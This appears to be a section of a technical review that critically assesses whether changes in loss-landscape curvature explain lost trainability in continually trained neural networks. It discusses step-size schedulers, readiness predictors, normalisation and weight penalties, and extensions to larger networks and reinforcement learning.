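Without noise, this step-size limit is the usual stability limit of 2/β. When noise dominates, it becomes roughly (2/β) × B‖g‖²/σ². If β is 100 and the noise in a batch has 99 times the squared length of the true gradient, the limit falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, although the curvature hasn't changed. Doubling the batch size would then nearly double the limit.

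This is a cautious limit, because it charges all the noise at the highest curvature. Noise along flat directions costs much less.

Noise adds a third kind of learning curve to the two in the table. If each gradient has noise variance s² along a direction with curvature λ, then for small step sizes α the loss stops falling at about αs²/4, whatever λ is. The curve jitters around that level, and reducing the step size lowers it. An improvement from smaller steps therefore doesn't prove that the loss was too sharp.

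In practice, Baveja and colleagues compare Adam's average multiplier directly with B‖g‖²/σ², leaving out the factor of 2/β. This makes the comparison easy to compute but removes curvature from the limit. The ratio measures signal relative to noise and doesn't determine a safe step size unless β is known.

### Curvature volatility

Their second warning sign is unstable curvature. They start from the sharpness adjusted for Adam, λ̄ = αλ₁, where α is Adam's average multiplier, and track its running mean μ and running variance σ_λ². Curvature volatility is

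Vol = σ_λ²/(μ + ε),

where ε is a small constant. This is the definition in the appendix. The main text replaces the running variance with the latest squared deviation from the mean, so a single bad estimate of the sharpness can make the volatility jump.

Suppose λ̄ averages 1 in two networks, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The volatility is 0.01 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Adam without momentum becomes unstable when λ̄ exceeds 2. By Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on how often a quantity can rise far above its mean, λ̄ can exceed 2 on at most 1% of steps in the first network but on up to 20% in the second, even though their average sharpness is the same.

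The formal argument for using volatility is weaker than this example. Baveja and colleagues model the error in the sharpest direction as shrinking by a factor of 1 − αλ̄ at each step, although λ̄ already includes α. With a multiplier of 0.01 and a sharpness of 300, λ̄ is 3 and training is unstable, but αλ̄ is only 0.03 and looks safe. They then require the effect of fluctuations to stay below a fraction c of the effect of the mean, which gives

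α ≤ 2cμ/(μ² + σ_λ²), or about 2c/Vol when the variance is much larger than μ².

In the inequality used for this step, the fluctuations make the error shrink faster on average, so the error can shrink without the restriction. The simplified limit also rises with average sharpness if the variance stays the same, whereas the ordinary stability limit falls as sharpness rises.

Volatility is better understood as a heuristic that tracked failure in these experiments. Under the L2 penalty, it rose before accuracy collapsed and continued to track the decline. Some of the rise may be measurement error, since the sharpness was estimated from a limited number of Hessian-vector products.

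### The step-size scheduler

Baveja and colleagues combine the two signals in one threshold for each layer,

α* = B‖ĝ‖²/(σ² + ‖ĝ‖² Vol),

so that either noisy gradients or volatile curvature lowers it. Every 40 updates, their scheduler compares the layer's average Adam multiplier with a value slightly below this threshold. If the multiplier is too high, the scheduler cuts that layer's learning rate by 1%. If it is comfortably low early in training, the scheduler raises the rate by 1%. Each task lasts about 20,000 updates, which leaves room for some 500 adjustments, enough to lower a learning rate more than a hundredfold.

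The scheduler was tested on 40 random-label MNIST tasks with three methods meant to keep networks trainable. With the L2 penalty, accuracy fell to chance under ordinary training but kept improving with the scheduler. With the Wasserstein penalty, accuracy declined mildly under ordinary training, and the scheduler kept it higher and steadier. With CReLU, the paired activation that always lets some gradient through, accuracy stayed near chance under ordinary training but rose from task to task with the scheduler.

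The CReLU result is weak evidence about lost trainability, because a network that performs near chance from the first task hasn't lost an ability it had at initialisation. Its learning rate was probably too high all along. Baveja and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they attribute the failure to the lack of a penalty that would moderate the step size.

The L2 result is more informative. The scheduler cut the learning rate sharply at the start and kept it far below the original 0.001. If a flat loss had been the only problem, smaller steps should have slowed learning. But the scheduler ran from the first task, so it may have kept the loss from flattening rather than helped a network whose loss was already flat. The Hessian rank stayed higher with the scheduler in the later rank plot, which supports this possibility.

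The ablations give mixed support for combining the signals. Under both penalties, the combined threshold worked best. With the Wasserstein penalty, using volatility alone was worse than ordinary training after the first few tasks, probably because it cut the learning rate too early. But with CReLU, networks using either signal alone performed poorly at first and then settled at a higher accuracy than those using the combined threshold.

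Controlling each layer separately also helped. The first layer crossed its threshold most often, and a scheduler that used one signal for the whole network slowed learning in the later layers unnecessarily. Baveja and colleagues also varied the length of each task from 100 to 500 passes through the data. With longer tasks, accuracy was higher and the scheduler settled on higher learning rates.

They write that the combined threshold predicts drops in accuracy better than either signal alone. To make the prediction, they take the share of steps on which any layer exceeds its threshold and rescale that share to fit the range of the observed accuracy curve. This tests whether the two curves have a similar shape, but not whether the threshold can forecast how badly a new network will fail.

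These results come from networks with two layers and 256 hidden units, trained on 21,000 images with three random seeds. The comparisons also don't include a simple hand-set decay of the learning rate. Baveja and colleagues note that their scheduler produces learning-rate curves much like such decays, so decay alone might account for much of the improvement.

### Predicting progress from the gradient

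In May 2026, Wang and colleagues, who constructed the stuck ReLU network with a nearly full-rank kernel, proposed a different predictor. They define trainability on a task as the fraction of the initial loss that a network removes in k steps of stochastic gradient descent, which they call the k-step gain. Their predictor, optimisation readiness, is the product of two quantities:

S = ‖g‖²/L, and R = ‖g‖²/E‖ĝ‖².

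Here L is the loss on the new task, g is its true gradient, and ĝ is the gradient from one batch. The strength S is large when the gradient is large relative to the loss. The reliability R is 1 when every batch gives the true gradient and near zero when the noise is much larger than the true gradient.

The measure follows from the same expansion as the noise limit. If the curvature is at most β everywhere, dividing the expected fall in the loss by L gives

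one-step gain ≥ ηS(1 − ηβ/(2R)).

This lower bound is positive when η is less than 2R/β, which is the limit derived above in different notation. It is largest at η = R/β, where it equals SR/(2β). The published theorem gives a looser bound, with a maximum half as large, but it also implies that, for a given β and a suitable step size, higher readiness guarantees more progress on the next step.

A second counterexample shows why reliability matters. Wang and colleagues construct a two-class problem in which individual examples have non-zero gradients that cancel exactly when averaged. With 100 inputs, the 99% rank of the tangent kernel is 98, but the full gradient is zero, so gradient descent on the full dataset never lowers the loss. Small batches still move the weights, but the first step is zero on average.

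The predictor was tested on networks saved every five tasks during training on Permuted MNIST and on a regression problem with slowly changing inputs. Each measure was scored by how often it picked the more trainable of two saved networks, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
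| Entropy rank of the features | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| 99% rank of the tangent kernel | 77.9% | Not measured | Not measured |
| 99% rank of the Hessian | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

Readiness was the most accurate predictor in every comparison. On Permuted MNIST, Hessian rank became less accurate over longer horizons, even though missing curvature should matter more as learning along the fast directions finishes. The share of active units predicted progress on Permuted MNIST worse than guessing, so networks with more active units usually made less progress.

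The Hessian result tests spectral collapse only indirectly. Wang and colleagues squared the eigenvalues before counting how many make up 99% of the total, which gives the largest even more influence. In the earlier spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100, fifty of 1 and 949 of 0.001, squaring lowers the 99% rank from 51 to 1. On Permuted MNIST, they also estimated the rank from the gradients of only 128 examples. They did not test the epsilon-rank or sharpness, so the table can't show which curvature account predicts better.

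The test also gives readiness an advantage. The saved networks learned with a step size of 0.001, and for small steps the one-step gain is approximately ηS, so ranking networks by S is close to ranking them by the result itself. In another test, with shuffled images of clothing, S alone was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 97.1% for readiness, so the reliability term added little. Even 100 steps is short compared with the 2,000 steps Lyle and colleagues allowed for their probe tasks. The results show that the gradient on a new task predicts early progress well, but not whether the network will eventually fit the task.

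Sharpness could cause errors in this prediction because readiness omits β, which the guarantee depends on. Two networks with the same readiness can behave very differently at a fixed step size if only one overshoots. On Permuted MNIST, some networks with high readiness made almost no progress. Overshooting is one possible explanation, but it can't be checked without sharpness measurements.

### Total curvature as a predictor

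Computing readiness requires labels from the new task, which may not be available in advance. *Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) proposes a predictor that doesn't need them. The predictor is the average squared length of the network's gradients on images of random coloured shapes, with each image's label sampled from the network's own predictions. Cheng proves that this quantity gives a lower bound on how much information about random labels the network can absorb in one very small step.

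Cheng presents the predictor as a measure of information capacity, but it also measures curvature. With labels sampled this way, the average squared gradient length equals the sum of the true Fisher matrix's eigenvalues. For cross-entropy, the predictor therefore amounts to the total Gauss-Newton curvature on the synthetic images.

Cheng trained a convolutional network with about 5.5 million parameters on Continual ImageNet and compared the measure with average test accuracy over the next ten tasks. With the overall trend across tasks removed, the correlation was 0.089, higher than for distance from the initial weights (0.073), weight size (0.046) or dormant units (0.034). It still explains less than 1% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Some of that variation is unavoidable because some pairs of classes are much harder to tell apart than others.

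Networks with more total curvature tended to do better, which slightly favours vanishing curvature over growing sharpness as the explanation for failure. But a few large eigenvalues can dominate the total, so we can't tell from it whether the useful curvature was in the bulk of the spectrum. Cheng did not compare the measure with sharpness or Hessian rank, and notes that testing whether it reflects a cause would require experiments that change plasticity directly.

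## Whether curvature is a cause or a symptom

Curvature can predict that a network will learn slowly without being the reason. To show that curvature is the cause, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the working units, the size of the weights and the optimiser the same, and see whether trainability changes. If curvature is the cause, a trainable network should become harder to train when given the curvature of a failed one, and restoring normal curvature in a failed network should make it trainable again.

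Curvature depends on the weights, the data and the loss, so nobody can change it and leave everything else alone. But it is possible to hold the rival explanations fixed. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and no biases, whose output is

a₁ max(0, w₁x₁) + a₂ max(0, w₂x₂).

There are two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 10), and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The table shows two sets of weights that compute the same function.

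| | w₁, a₁ | w₂, a₂ | Outputs | Sum of squared weights | Non-zero Gauss-Newton curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3, ⅓ | 1, 1 | 1 and 10 | 11.1 | 9.1 and 200 |
| Network B | 1, 1 | 3, ⅓ | 1 and 10 | 11.1 | 2 and 911 |

In both networks, the same units are active on the same inputs, and the total weight size is equal. We then change the target for the second example slightly and train both networks by gradient descent with a step size of 0.005. At that step size, training is stable only if the curvature is below 400. Network A removes almost all of the new error in one step, while each step in network B multiplies the error by about −3.6. Dead units, total weight size and the optimiser cannot explain the difference, so curvature is a cause here in any useful sense.

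Most published remedies for lost trainability change the weights or the activations, and curvature changes as a result.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation takes a layer's values on each example, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues compared it with several other remedies in their classification games. They used a fully connected network, a convolutional network, an 18-layer residual network and a small vision transformer. They added layer normalisation only to the first two. Standard versions of the other two already contain normalisation layers.

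Layer normalisation reduced the loss of plasticity, as did resetting the last layer whenever the targets updated. Weight decay (an L2 penalty on the weights) did not help in these games, and neither did shrinking all the weights and adding small random values to them. The researchers concluded that the best remedies are those that smooth the loss landscape. For most of the remedies, though, the idea that they smooth the landscape was a conjecture from earlier work.

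In convolutional networks trained with a regression loss, sharpness rose during training without layer normalisation and stayed stable with it. The effect was larger in the network with larger outputs, which fits the later experiments on large target means. Layer normalisation directly limits the size of the features, which may be why sharpness was lower.

Layer normalisation also affects the units, but two tests by Lyle and colleagues in 2024 suggest that this is not its main benefit. Dividing by the standard deviation produced more of the improvement than subtracting the mean. They also shifted the normalised inputs of ReLU units by +1 or −1, away from the point where the units switch on and off. The slopes of the units then varied less across inputs, but in many cases the networks still did better than networks without normalisation. Lyle and colleagues suggest that a stable range of activations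 matters more than the exact range. A stable range also stabilises the gradients and the curvature, so the tests count against the explanation based on the units but do not show that curvature is the cause.

The largest test used double DQN agents on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. Adding layer normalisation after each hidden layer, with no other changes or tuning, improved scores across the benchmark. Lyle and colleagues say they cannot definitively attribute the improvement to better plasticity. They write that in many of the games that improved, the original agent had an ill-conditioned Hessian or nearly parallel gradients. However, they found no obvious correlation between the Hessian spectrum and performance in the same games, so the first observation is weak evidence.

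### Keeping weights close to their initial distribution

Lewandowski and colleagues tested two penalties that keep a network close to its starting point. Regenerative regularisation, which others had proposed, penalises the squared distance of each weight from its own initial value. Their own Wasserstein penalty compares sorted lists. If θ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest weight in a layer, the penalty for that layer is

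Σᵢ (θ₍ᵢ₎ now − θ₍ᵢ₎ at initialisation)².

Suppose three weights start at −1, 0 and 2 and move to 2, −1 and 0. The regenerative penalty is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The Wasserstein penalty is zero, because the layer still contains the same three numbers. Weights can therefore move further from their starting values under the Wasserstein penalty, and they did so in the experiments.

On random-label MNIST, Permuted MNIST, random-label CIFAR-10 and Continual ImageNet, both penalties preserved trainability and the Hessian rank. The Wasserstein penalty gave the lowest error on the last two and was less sensitive to its strength than the regenerative penalty or weight decay. An 18-layer residual network with batch normalisation, which normalises each unit's values across a batch, still lost plasticity without a penalty. With one, its error stayed slightly above the lowest the unpenalised network had reached.

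The penalties separate the effect of curvature from that of feature rank, which often fell in the penalised networks even though they kept learning and their Hessian rank stayed high. Curvature is still confounded with weight size, because the Wasserstein penalty also constrains the weights. When that penalty is zero, the sum of squared weights in each layer is the same as at initialisation.

Nor does either penalty contain any measure of curvature. The Wasserstein penalty cannot even tell a full-rank weight matrix from a rank-one matrix with the same entries:

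- With rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), a 2 × 2 matrix has two singular values of 1.
- With rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), it has singular values of about 1.41 and 0.

Both contain two ones and two zeros, so moving from one to the other adds no penalty. The penalty does not enforce whatever keeps the Hessian rank high in these networks.

A high rank is also not enough, since Baveja and colleagues' L2-penalised network failed despite having one.

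### L2-ER and its rivals

Prakash and colleagues designed a remedy specifically to prevent spectral collapse. Their method, L2-ER, minimises

task loss + λ‖θ‖² − β × (effective rank of the features),

where λ and β set the strength of each part. The effective rank is the entropy rank, computed from the singular values of the activations in each layer. The method stores activations for a number of steps, then takes a separate gradient step to raise their rank. It never computes the Hessian, and relies on the Kronecker approximation to connect feature rank to curvature.

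They compared L2-ER with six baselines, including continual backpropagation, which regularly reinitialises a few units that contribute little, and spectral regularisation, which keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix near a fixed target. In the table, "kept" means the network maintained its plasticity.

| Method | Acts on | Permuted MNIST | Continual ImageNet | Growing CIFAR-100 | Robot with changing friction |
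|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Effective-rank term alone | Activations | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| L2 penalty alone | Weights | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | Activations and weights | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Continual backpropagation | Units | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept (with L2) |
| Spectral regularisation | Weights | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
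| L2-ER | Activations and weights | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

L2-ER is the only method that worked in all four settings, but the results for the other methods don't fit the theory behind it well. The Kronecker argument supports the effective-rank term, but that term alone worked in none of the settings. Lewandowski and colleagues had a similar result with a different feature-rank penalty. The L2 penalty, which limits the size of the weights, was enough in three of the four settings. The effective-rank term seems to matter mainly on Continual ImageNet, where the L2 penalty failed alone but worked once the term was added.

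Even that comparison did not keep the optimiser settings fixed. Prakash and colleagues tuned each method separately, and on Continual ImageNet they chose a step size of 0.0001 for L2 alone and 0.001 for L2-ER. The rank term may make the larger step possible, or the larger step may account for part of the improvement.

The failure of layer normalisation with L2 on Permuted MNIST is also less informative than it looks, because a stronger L2 penalty might have prevented it. The L2 coefficient listed for that combination is 0.00001, a hundredth of the one that worked best for L2 alone. The value 0.00001 is not among the three listed as tried, so one of the entries is probably a mistake.

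### What an L2 penalty does to curvature

If the effective-rank term is supposed to preserve curvature, why does it need an L2 penalty at all? Prakash and colleagues give an argument based on eigenvalues. The residual R can lower a Gauss-Newton eigenvalue by at most ‖R‖, while a penalty of q‖θ‖² raises every eigenvalue by 2q. If λ⁺ is the smallest positive Gauss-Newton eigenvalue and

2q > ‖R‖ − λ⁺,

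then every direction with positive Gauss-Newton curvature also has positive curvature in the penalised loss.

The algebra is right, but the added curvature comes from the penalty, not the task loss. Prakash and colleagues also write that the penalty shifts the eigenvalues of the weighted tangent kernel C^½JJᵀC^½ and so keeps more of them above the threshold for fast learning. The penalty cannot do this at fixed weights, because the kernel contains only the derivatives of the outputs and the curvature of the task loss, neither of which depends on q.

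A linear model with squared error shows what the extra curvature does. Consider one pattern of outputs across the examples, with kernel eigenvalue λ. Let z be the size of the network's output along that pattern and y the target. One step of gradient descent on the penalised loss gives

z ← z − ηλ(z − y) − 2ηqz.

Each step now multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − η(λ + 2q), so z converges faster, but to λy/(λ + 2q) instead of y.

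Suppose λ = 0.001, the step size is 0.1, the target is 1 and the output starts at 0. Without a penalty, the output reaches only about 0.095 after 1,000 steps. A penalty with 2q = 0.1 raises the curvature along this direction by a factor of 101. The output then settles at about 0.0099, roughly a tenth of what it reached without the penalty. The network fits the target worse, even though the direction counts as fast by the eigenvalue test.

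This pull towards zero helps directly in one situation, when the old task has left the output far above the new target. If the output starts at 10 and the target is 1, the initial error is 9, and without a penalty about 8.1 of it remains after 1,000 steps. With the penalty, the output falls almost to zero and the error ends up near 1 in size. The penalty has removed what the old task left behind, but the network still hasn't learned the new target.

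The shift is also too small to explain the measurements. On Continual ImageNet, the chosen coefficient for L2-ER was 0.001, which adds 0.002 to each eigenvalue. The threshold for counting an eigenvalue was 0.03, fifteen times the size of that shift. Even if the measured Hessian had included the penalty, the penalty could not have lifted a near-zero eigenvalue over the threshold.

An L2 penalty can still preserve the curvature of the task loss, but only through its effect on the weights. Smaller weights keep a classifier from becoming overconfident, and they raise the curvature in normalised layers. Lewandowski and colleagues measured the Hessian without the penalty term, so the rank that their regularisers preserved is a property of the task loss. This preserved rank is better evidence than the eigenvalue shift that the penalty adds. But because the penalty acts through the weights, weight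 growth is the earlier cause, and curvature at most transmits its effect.

### Several causes or one common path

In 2024, Lyle and colleagues proposed that networks lose trainability through several independent mechanisms. They call this a Swiss cheese model, after the idea that a stack of slices leaves no way through if the holes are in different places. A remedy for one mechanism doesn't stop the others, so the best approach is to combine a good remedy for each.

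Their main combination is layer normalisation with an L2 penalty. Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to each unit in a stable range, and the penalty stops the weights from growing. In one test, fully connected networks that used both learned 200 successive sets of random CIFAR-10 labels, with 200,000 steps on each, and their final accuracy stayed close to 100%. Resetting saturated units worked better than ordinary training but sometimes slowed learning within a task.

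Their experiments with value learning show how fixing one problem can expose another. To avoid large regression targets, they turned each target into probabilities on the two nearest whole numbers and trained the network with cross-entropy. A target of 3.7, for example, becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, this appeared to remove the loss of plasticity completely.

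With a discount factor of 0, however, the same change caused a failure. The target is then the immediate reward of 0 or 1, so all the probability falls on one number and the network becomes almost certain of its predictions. The loss spiked when the network was given new targets. Mixing a little uniform probability into the training targets fixed this. Large targets and overconfident predictions were therefore separate problems that needed different fixes.

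Prakash and colleagues defend the curvature explanation by arguing that dead units, growing weights and falling feature rank are aspects of one phenomenon, and that the remedies work because they all prevent spectral collapse. On this view, a combination of remedies succeeds where a single one fails because each remedy preserves some of the curvature.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Lyle and colleagues compared the tangent kernels of three networks that had lost plasticity: one trained on large target means, one with many dead ReLU units, and one with leaky ReLU units trained on random labels. In all three, the off-diagonal entries were close to a low-rank matrix, although the training problems were quite different. Several causes could therefore damage the kernel in a similar way, and that damage could then slow learning.

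The reply cannot establish that last link. With squared error and nearly constant derivatives, the kernel and the initial errors determine the whole course of learning. Any remedy that keeps such a network trainable, whether by reviving units, shrinking weights or something else, must therefore leave the kernel with large eigenvalues along the patterns of error. Successful remedies do preserve the spectrum, but they would also do so if the kernel were just another description of how easily the network learns.

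The evidence for the reply also has gaps. Prakash and colleagues show spectra for ordinary training, L2, the effective-rank term, continual backpropagation and L2-ER, but not for spectral regularisation or for layer normalisation with L2, the combination central to the rival explanation. In the main results they describe L2 as losing plasticity on Continual ImageNet, but in the caption to the spectra they list it among the methods that preserved plasticity.

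The most convincing evidence is that the curvature spectrum tracks plasticity even when the same method works on one benchmark and fails on another. Continual backpropagation kept a broad spectrum and its plasticity on Continual ImageNet, but lost both on the growing CIFAR-100 sequence. Because the method was the same, this link is harder to dismiss as a side effect of it. However, the paper describes its curvature count as unreliable on the CIFAR-100 sequence.

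### Tests aimed directly at curvature

Remedies that target the loss landscape provide better evidence on whether curvature is a cause than remedies that happen to alter it. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues tested two such targeted remedies, along with a penalty that keeps part of the features near their initial values. All three improved final performance on some of the changing tasks, but none consistently did better than layer normalisation combined with L2 regularisation.

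One of the two was a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. For a loss of ½λx², the gradient is λx, and its square equals 2λ times the loss. At a given loss, the penalty is therefore larger where the curvature is higher, which pushes the network towards flatter regions. This tests whether growing sharpness is the cause of lost trainability. If the problem is that most directions have become too flat, there is no reason to expect the penalty to help.

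The other was Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales the gradient of each weight matrix using statistics from earlier gradients. It takes smaller steps in directions where gradients have been large and bigger steps where they have been small. If an uneven spectrum slows learning, this rescaling should at least partly compensate for it.

These results are the closest thing to a direct test of the curvature accounts, and they are unfavourable to both. They are stronger evidence than results from another remedy that preserves weights and curvature together. But they are far from refuting either account, partly because every network in the comparison already had layer normalisation and none of the three alternatives included an L2 penalty.

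That choice put the gradient penalty at a disadvantage. In a layer followed by normalisation, larger weights mean smaller gradients, so the network can reduce the penalty by growing its weights. Weight growth was one of the reasons these normalised networks lost plasticity in long runs, and the L2 penalty in the winning combination prevents this growth. The gradient penalty also vanishes once the network fits every example, however sharp the loss is there.

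Shampoo is weak in a different way because its statistics come from gradients, so after a task change they reflect the old task, much as Adam's running averages do. It also treats each layer separately, so it cannot correct curvature that involves several layers. The comparison measured how well the networks learned, not how much either method changed the curvature of the next task.

Kastner and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by building uneven singular values into new networks. These networks learned slowly, and neither long training nor total weight growth can explain why. But the test does not isolate curvature, because small singular values also weaken the signals that pass between layers.

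A sharper test would start from one saved network that has lost its trainability and change only how it trains on the next task. One copy would use the ordinary optimiser. Another would use exact Gauss-Newton steps, which divide each component of the gradient by its curvature plus a small constant μ. For squared error, while the derivatives stay nearly constant, one such step multiplies the error along a direction with curvature λ by

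μ/(λ + μ).

With μ = 0.0001, a single step removes more than 99% of the error whether the curvature is 0.01 or 100. Gradient descent would correct the flatter direction 10,000 times more slowly than the steeper one. Where the curvature is exactly zero, as it is for a dead unit's weights, the step changes nothing.

Both copies would begin with identical weights, units and curvature. If the Gauss-Newton copy learned as quickly as a fresh network trained in the same way, uneven curvature would have been the obstacle, whatever had produced it. If it stayed stuck, either the network would have lost those directions altogether or the cause would lie elsewhere. The calculation takes too much computing power for large networks but is easy for the one that Lewandowski and colleagues used to check their Hessian estimates. That network has only about 3,600 parameters and loses plasticity in much the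 same way as the larger ones.

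## Whether the findings hold for larger networks, gradual change and reinforcement learning

Curvature is easy to measure in a network with 3,600 parameters, but most networks in use are far larger, and their data rarely change as abruptly as when labels are redrawn. Larger networks also lose trainability, though more slowly, and gradual changes reduce it much less. Few of the experiments that show this measured curvature, so the evidence for lost trainability covers more settings than the evidence for any explanation of it.

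### Larger networks

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues varied the width of the networks in their classification games, using fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and a convolutional network widened up to the memory limit of a single graphics processor. In several combinations of architecture and images, wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest convolutional network still lost some. Lyle and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is unlikely to hold back a large enough network on a simple enough task. Plasticity still declined where the architecture suited the data poorly, as with fully connected networks on colour photographs. They do not report curvature for the different widths, so the comparison can't show whether wider networks did better because they sharpened less.

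Lewandowski and colleagues varied the width of networks with four hidden layers and the depth of networks with 800 units per layer. Increasing either delayed the rise in error and slightly lowered the level at which it settled. They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, for only 20 passes through the random-label CIFAR-10 images per task. Unlike their smaller convolutional networks, it improved over the first few tasks before it lost plasticity. Its Hessian rank fell as its error rose.

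This extends the link between rank and trainability to a network with about 11 million parameters, but the rank estimate is less certain at that size because Lewandowski and colleagues checked their empirical Fisher method against the exact Hessian only in the 3,600-parameter network. Batch normalisation is another difficulty, because the method needs a separate gradient for each image, but during training batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch.

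Remedies don't always carry over between architectures either. Liu and Mou found that an L2 penalty kept ResNet-18 close to perfect accuracy on random labels for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. But a small fully connected network on random-label MNIST collapsed as quickly with the same kind of penalty as without it, even with layer normalisation and penalty strengths from 0.0000001 to 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiments, in which fully connected networks with both remedies learned 200 sets of random labels.

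### Gradual change

In 2024, Lyle and colleagues tested whether sudden changes do more harm than gradual ones by redrawing between 1% and 100% of the random CIFAR-10 labels at each change. Every convolutional network trained for the equivalent of 4 million steps and saw the same total number of redrawn labels. For example, one network might get a complete new set every 100,000 steps, and another 1% new labels every 1,000 steps. Redrawing 1% at a time did little harm, but at 10% the networks declined much faster. The pattern was similar with ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

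The damage therefore depends on how much changes at once, not just on how much changes overall. Several accounts predict this, because a small change leaves the network close to the valley floor and also produces fewer confident mistakes to correct. The researchers report no curvature measurements for this experiment that could help separate these explanations.

Liu and Mou blended tasks in three ways. When labels changed, the targets shifted gradually from the old label to equal probabilities for all classes, then to the new label. When pixels moved, each image was a weighted average of its old and new versions. The third method gradually replaced examples from the old task with examples from the new one. In the main experiments, each transition had 50 steps.

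A fully connected network trained to memorise random labels for 5,120 MNIST images fell from 100% accuracy to chance within about 50 abrupt changes. When each change was spread over 50 steps, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect, apart from a slight decline after task 35. Spreading each change over two steps helped only partly. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, showed the same pattern when it learned a series of artificial ciphers.

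Part of the benefit may come from how the labels fade, which removes the network's confident mistakes before the new labels arrive. Halfway through the transition, the network learns to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.3 on any label. If it had given the new label a probability of 0.1%, its loss would be 6.9. This effect can't be the whole explanation, though, because mixing examples from the two tasks also largely preserved trainability.

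Liu and Mou found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue was lower when the transitions had more steps. (Their main text calls it an eigenvalue of the weight matrices, but the appendix identifies it as the Hessian's.) The growing-sharpness account predicts this result, but there are other explanations. One is that the share of dormant units also fell. Low sharpness could also be a result of successful learning if the measurements used a loss that the network had already trained on, because a classifier's sharpness drops once it fits its labels confidently. The paper doesn't report the rank or the bulk of the eigenvalues, so it doesn't test the vanishing-curvature account.

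The paper also includes a proof that gradient descent can follow a minimum that moves in small enough steps. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction near the minimum, so it does not cover the flat directions described by the vanishing-curvature account. It guarantees convergence, but not how fast. Each small change can raise the upper bound on curvature by a factor of (1 + ε)² and lower the lower bound by the same factor, where ε limits the size of the change. With ε = 0.01, the ratio between the two bounds grows about sevenfold over a 50-step transition in the worst case, so the proof does not rule out learning becoming slower with every task.

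Both experiments measure how well networks adapt to the changes they are trained on. Neither trains a copy of a gradually trained network on an abruptly different task, so they don't show whether gradual training preserves trainability in general or only avoids the changes that would reveal that trainability has been lost.

Changes in real data can be sudden too. In Lyle and colleagues' experiment with wildlife photographs, networks trained for 2,000 steps on each of 20 randomly chosen camera locations in turn. Some locations were harder than others, so the loss did not rise steadily. But networks without layer normalisation and an L2 penalty fell further and further behind networks with both.

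### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines gradual and sudden change. Evidence on curvature in this setting is limited. The Hessian spectra of Atari agents showed no obvious relationship with their scores, and layer normalisation raised those scores for reasons that remain uncertain.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose observations or actions contained random noise. The agents controlled three simulated bodies: a walking humanoid, a running four-legged robot and an easier two-legged runner. Each agent had one network that chose its actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. Some agents also had layer normalisation, some had their networks completely reset every 200,000 steps, and some had both.

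To measure plasticity throughout training, Bordne and Biedenkapp changed the 2023 probe task. In the original probe, a network must fit arbitrary values within 1 of its average prediction, so a network whose predictions vary widely between inputs starts with a larger error. If its predictions have a standard deviation of 10, its initial mean squared error is about 100.5, compared with 0.5 for a fresh network whose predictions hardly vary. The trained network has to erase what it has learned before it can fit the new values.

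In the revised probe, the target for each input is the network's own prediction plus the sine of a random angle, so every network starts with an error of about 0.5. Plasticity is the fraction of this error that training removes in a fixed number of steps. Lyle and colleagues computed Hessians on a very similar loss in 2023, so researchers could use this probe to compare curvature and trainability on the same loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp instead tracked the critic's plasticity and its largest predictions.

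The results differ between tasks. With the four-legged robot, most agents that did no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noisier observations made this outcome more common. With the humanoid, agents often failed after losing only a little plasticity. With the two-legged runner, noise left the critics more plastic on average, and the more plastic agents did slightly worse. So low plasticity can accompany failure in one task and adequate performance in another.

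The timing also differs from the slow decline on Continual ImageNet. In the two harder tasks, the critics lost the most plasticity very early in training, and the drop after each reset became smaller. Resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise, though not under action noise.

The worst failure occurred because the predictions of the four-legged robot's ordinary critic grew enormously under heavy observation noise, and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that preventing this divergence matters more in noisy environments than preventing agents from overfitting their early data.

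Predictions can diverge even when the curvature is ideal. Suppose a critic has one weight, w, and predicts a value of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 always leads to state 2, there is never any reward, and the critic trains only on state 1. Its target y is then 2γw, where γ is the discount factor. The loss for a fixed target, ½(w − y)², has a curvature of 1 everywhere. But the target moves with w, so each step gives

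w ← w − η(w − 2γw) = [1 + η(2γ − 1)]w.

If γ is above ½, w grows at any positive step size η. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, it grows by 9.8% per step and more than a hundredfold in 50 steps, although the correct value is zero.

Prakash and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because it assumes the targets stay fixed while the network trains on a task. In the example, the error grows even though the curvature and step size are both moderate. The moving targets start this growth, though curvature may do further damage once the predictions are large.

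### Language models

No published experiment appears to test directly whether curvature explains lost trainability in a large language model. Most related work measures how well a model retains old abilities during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). Retention is different from trainability, since a model can forget a great deal and still learn the new data easily.

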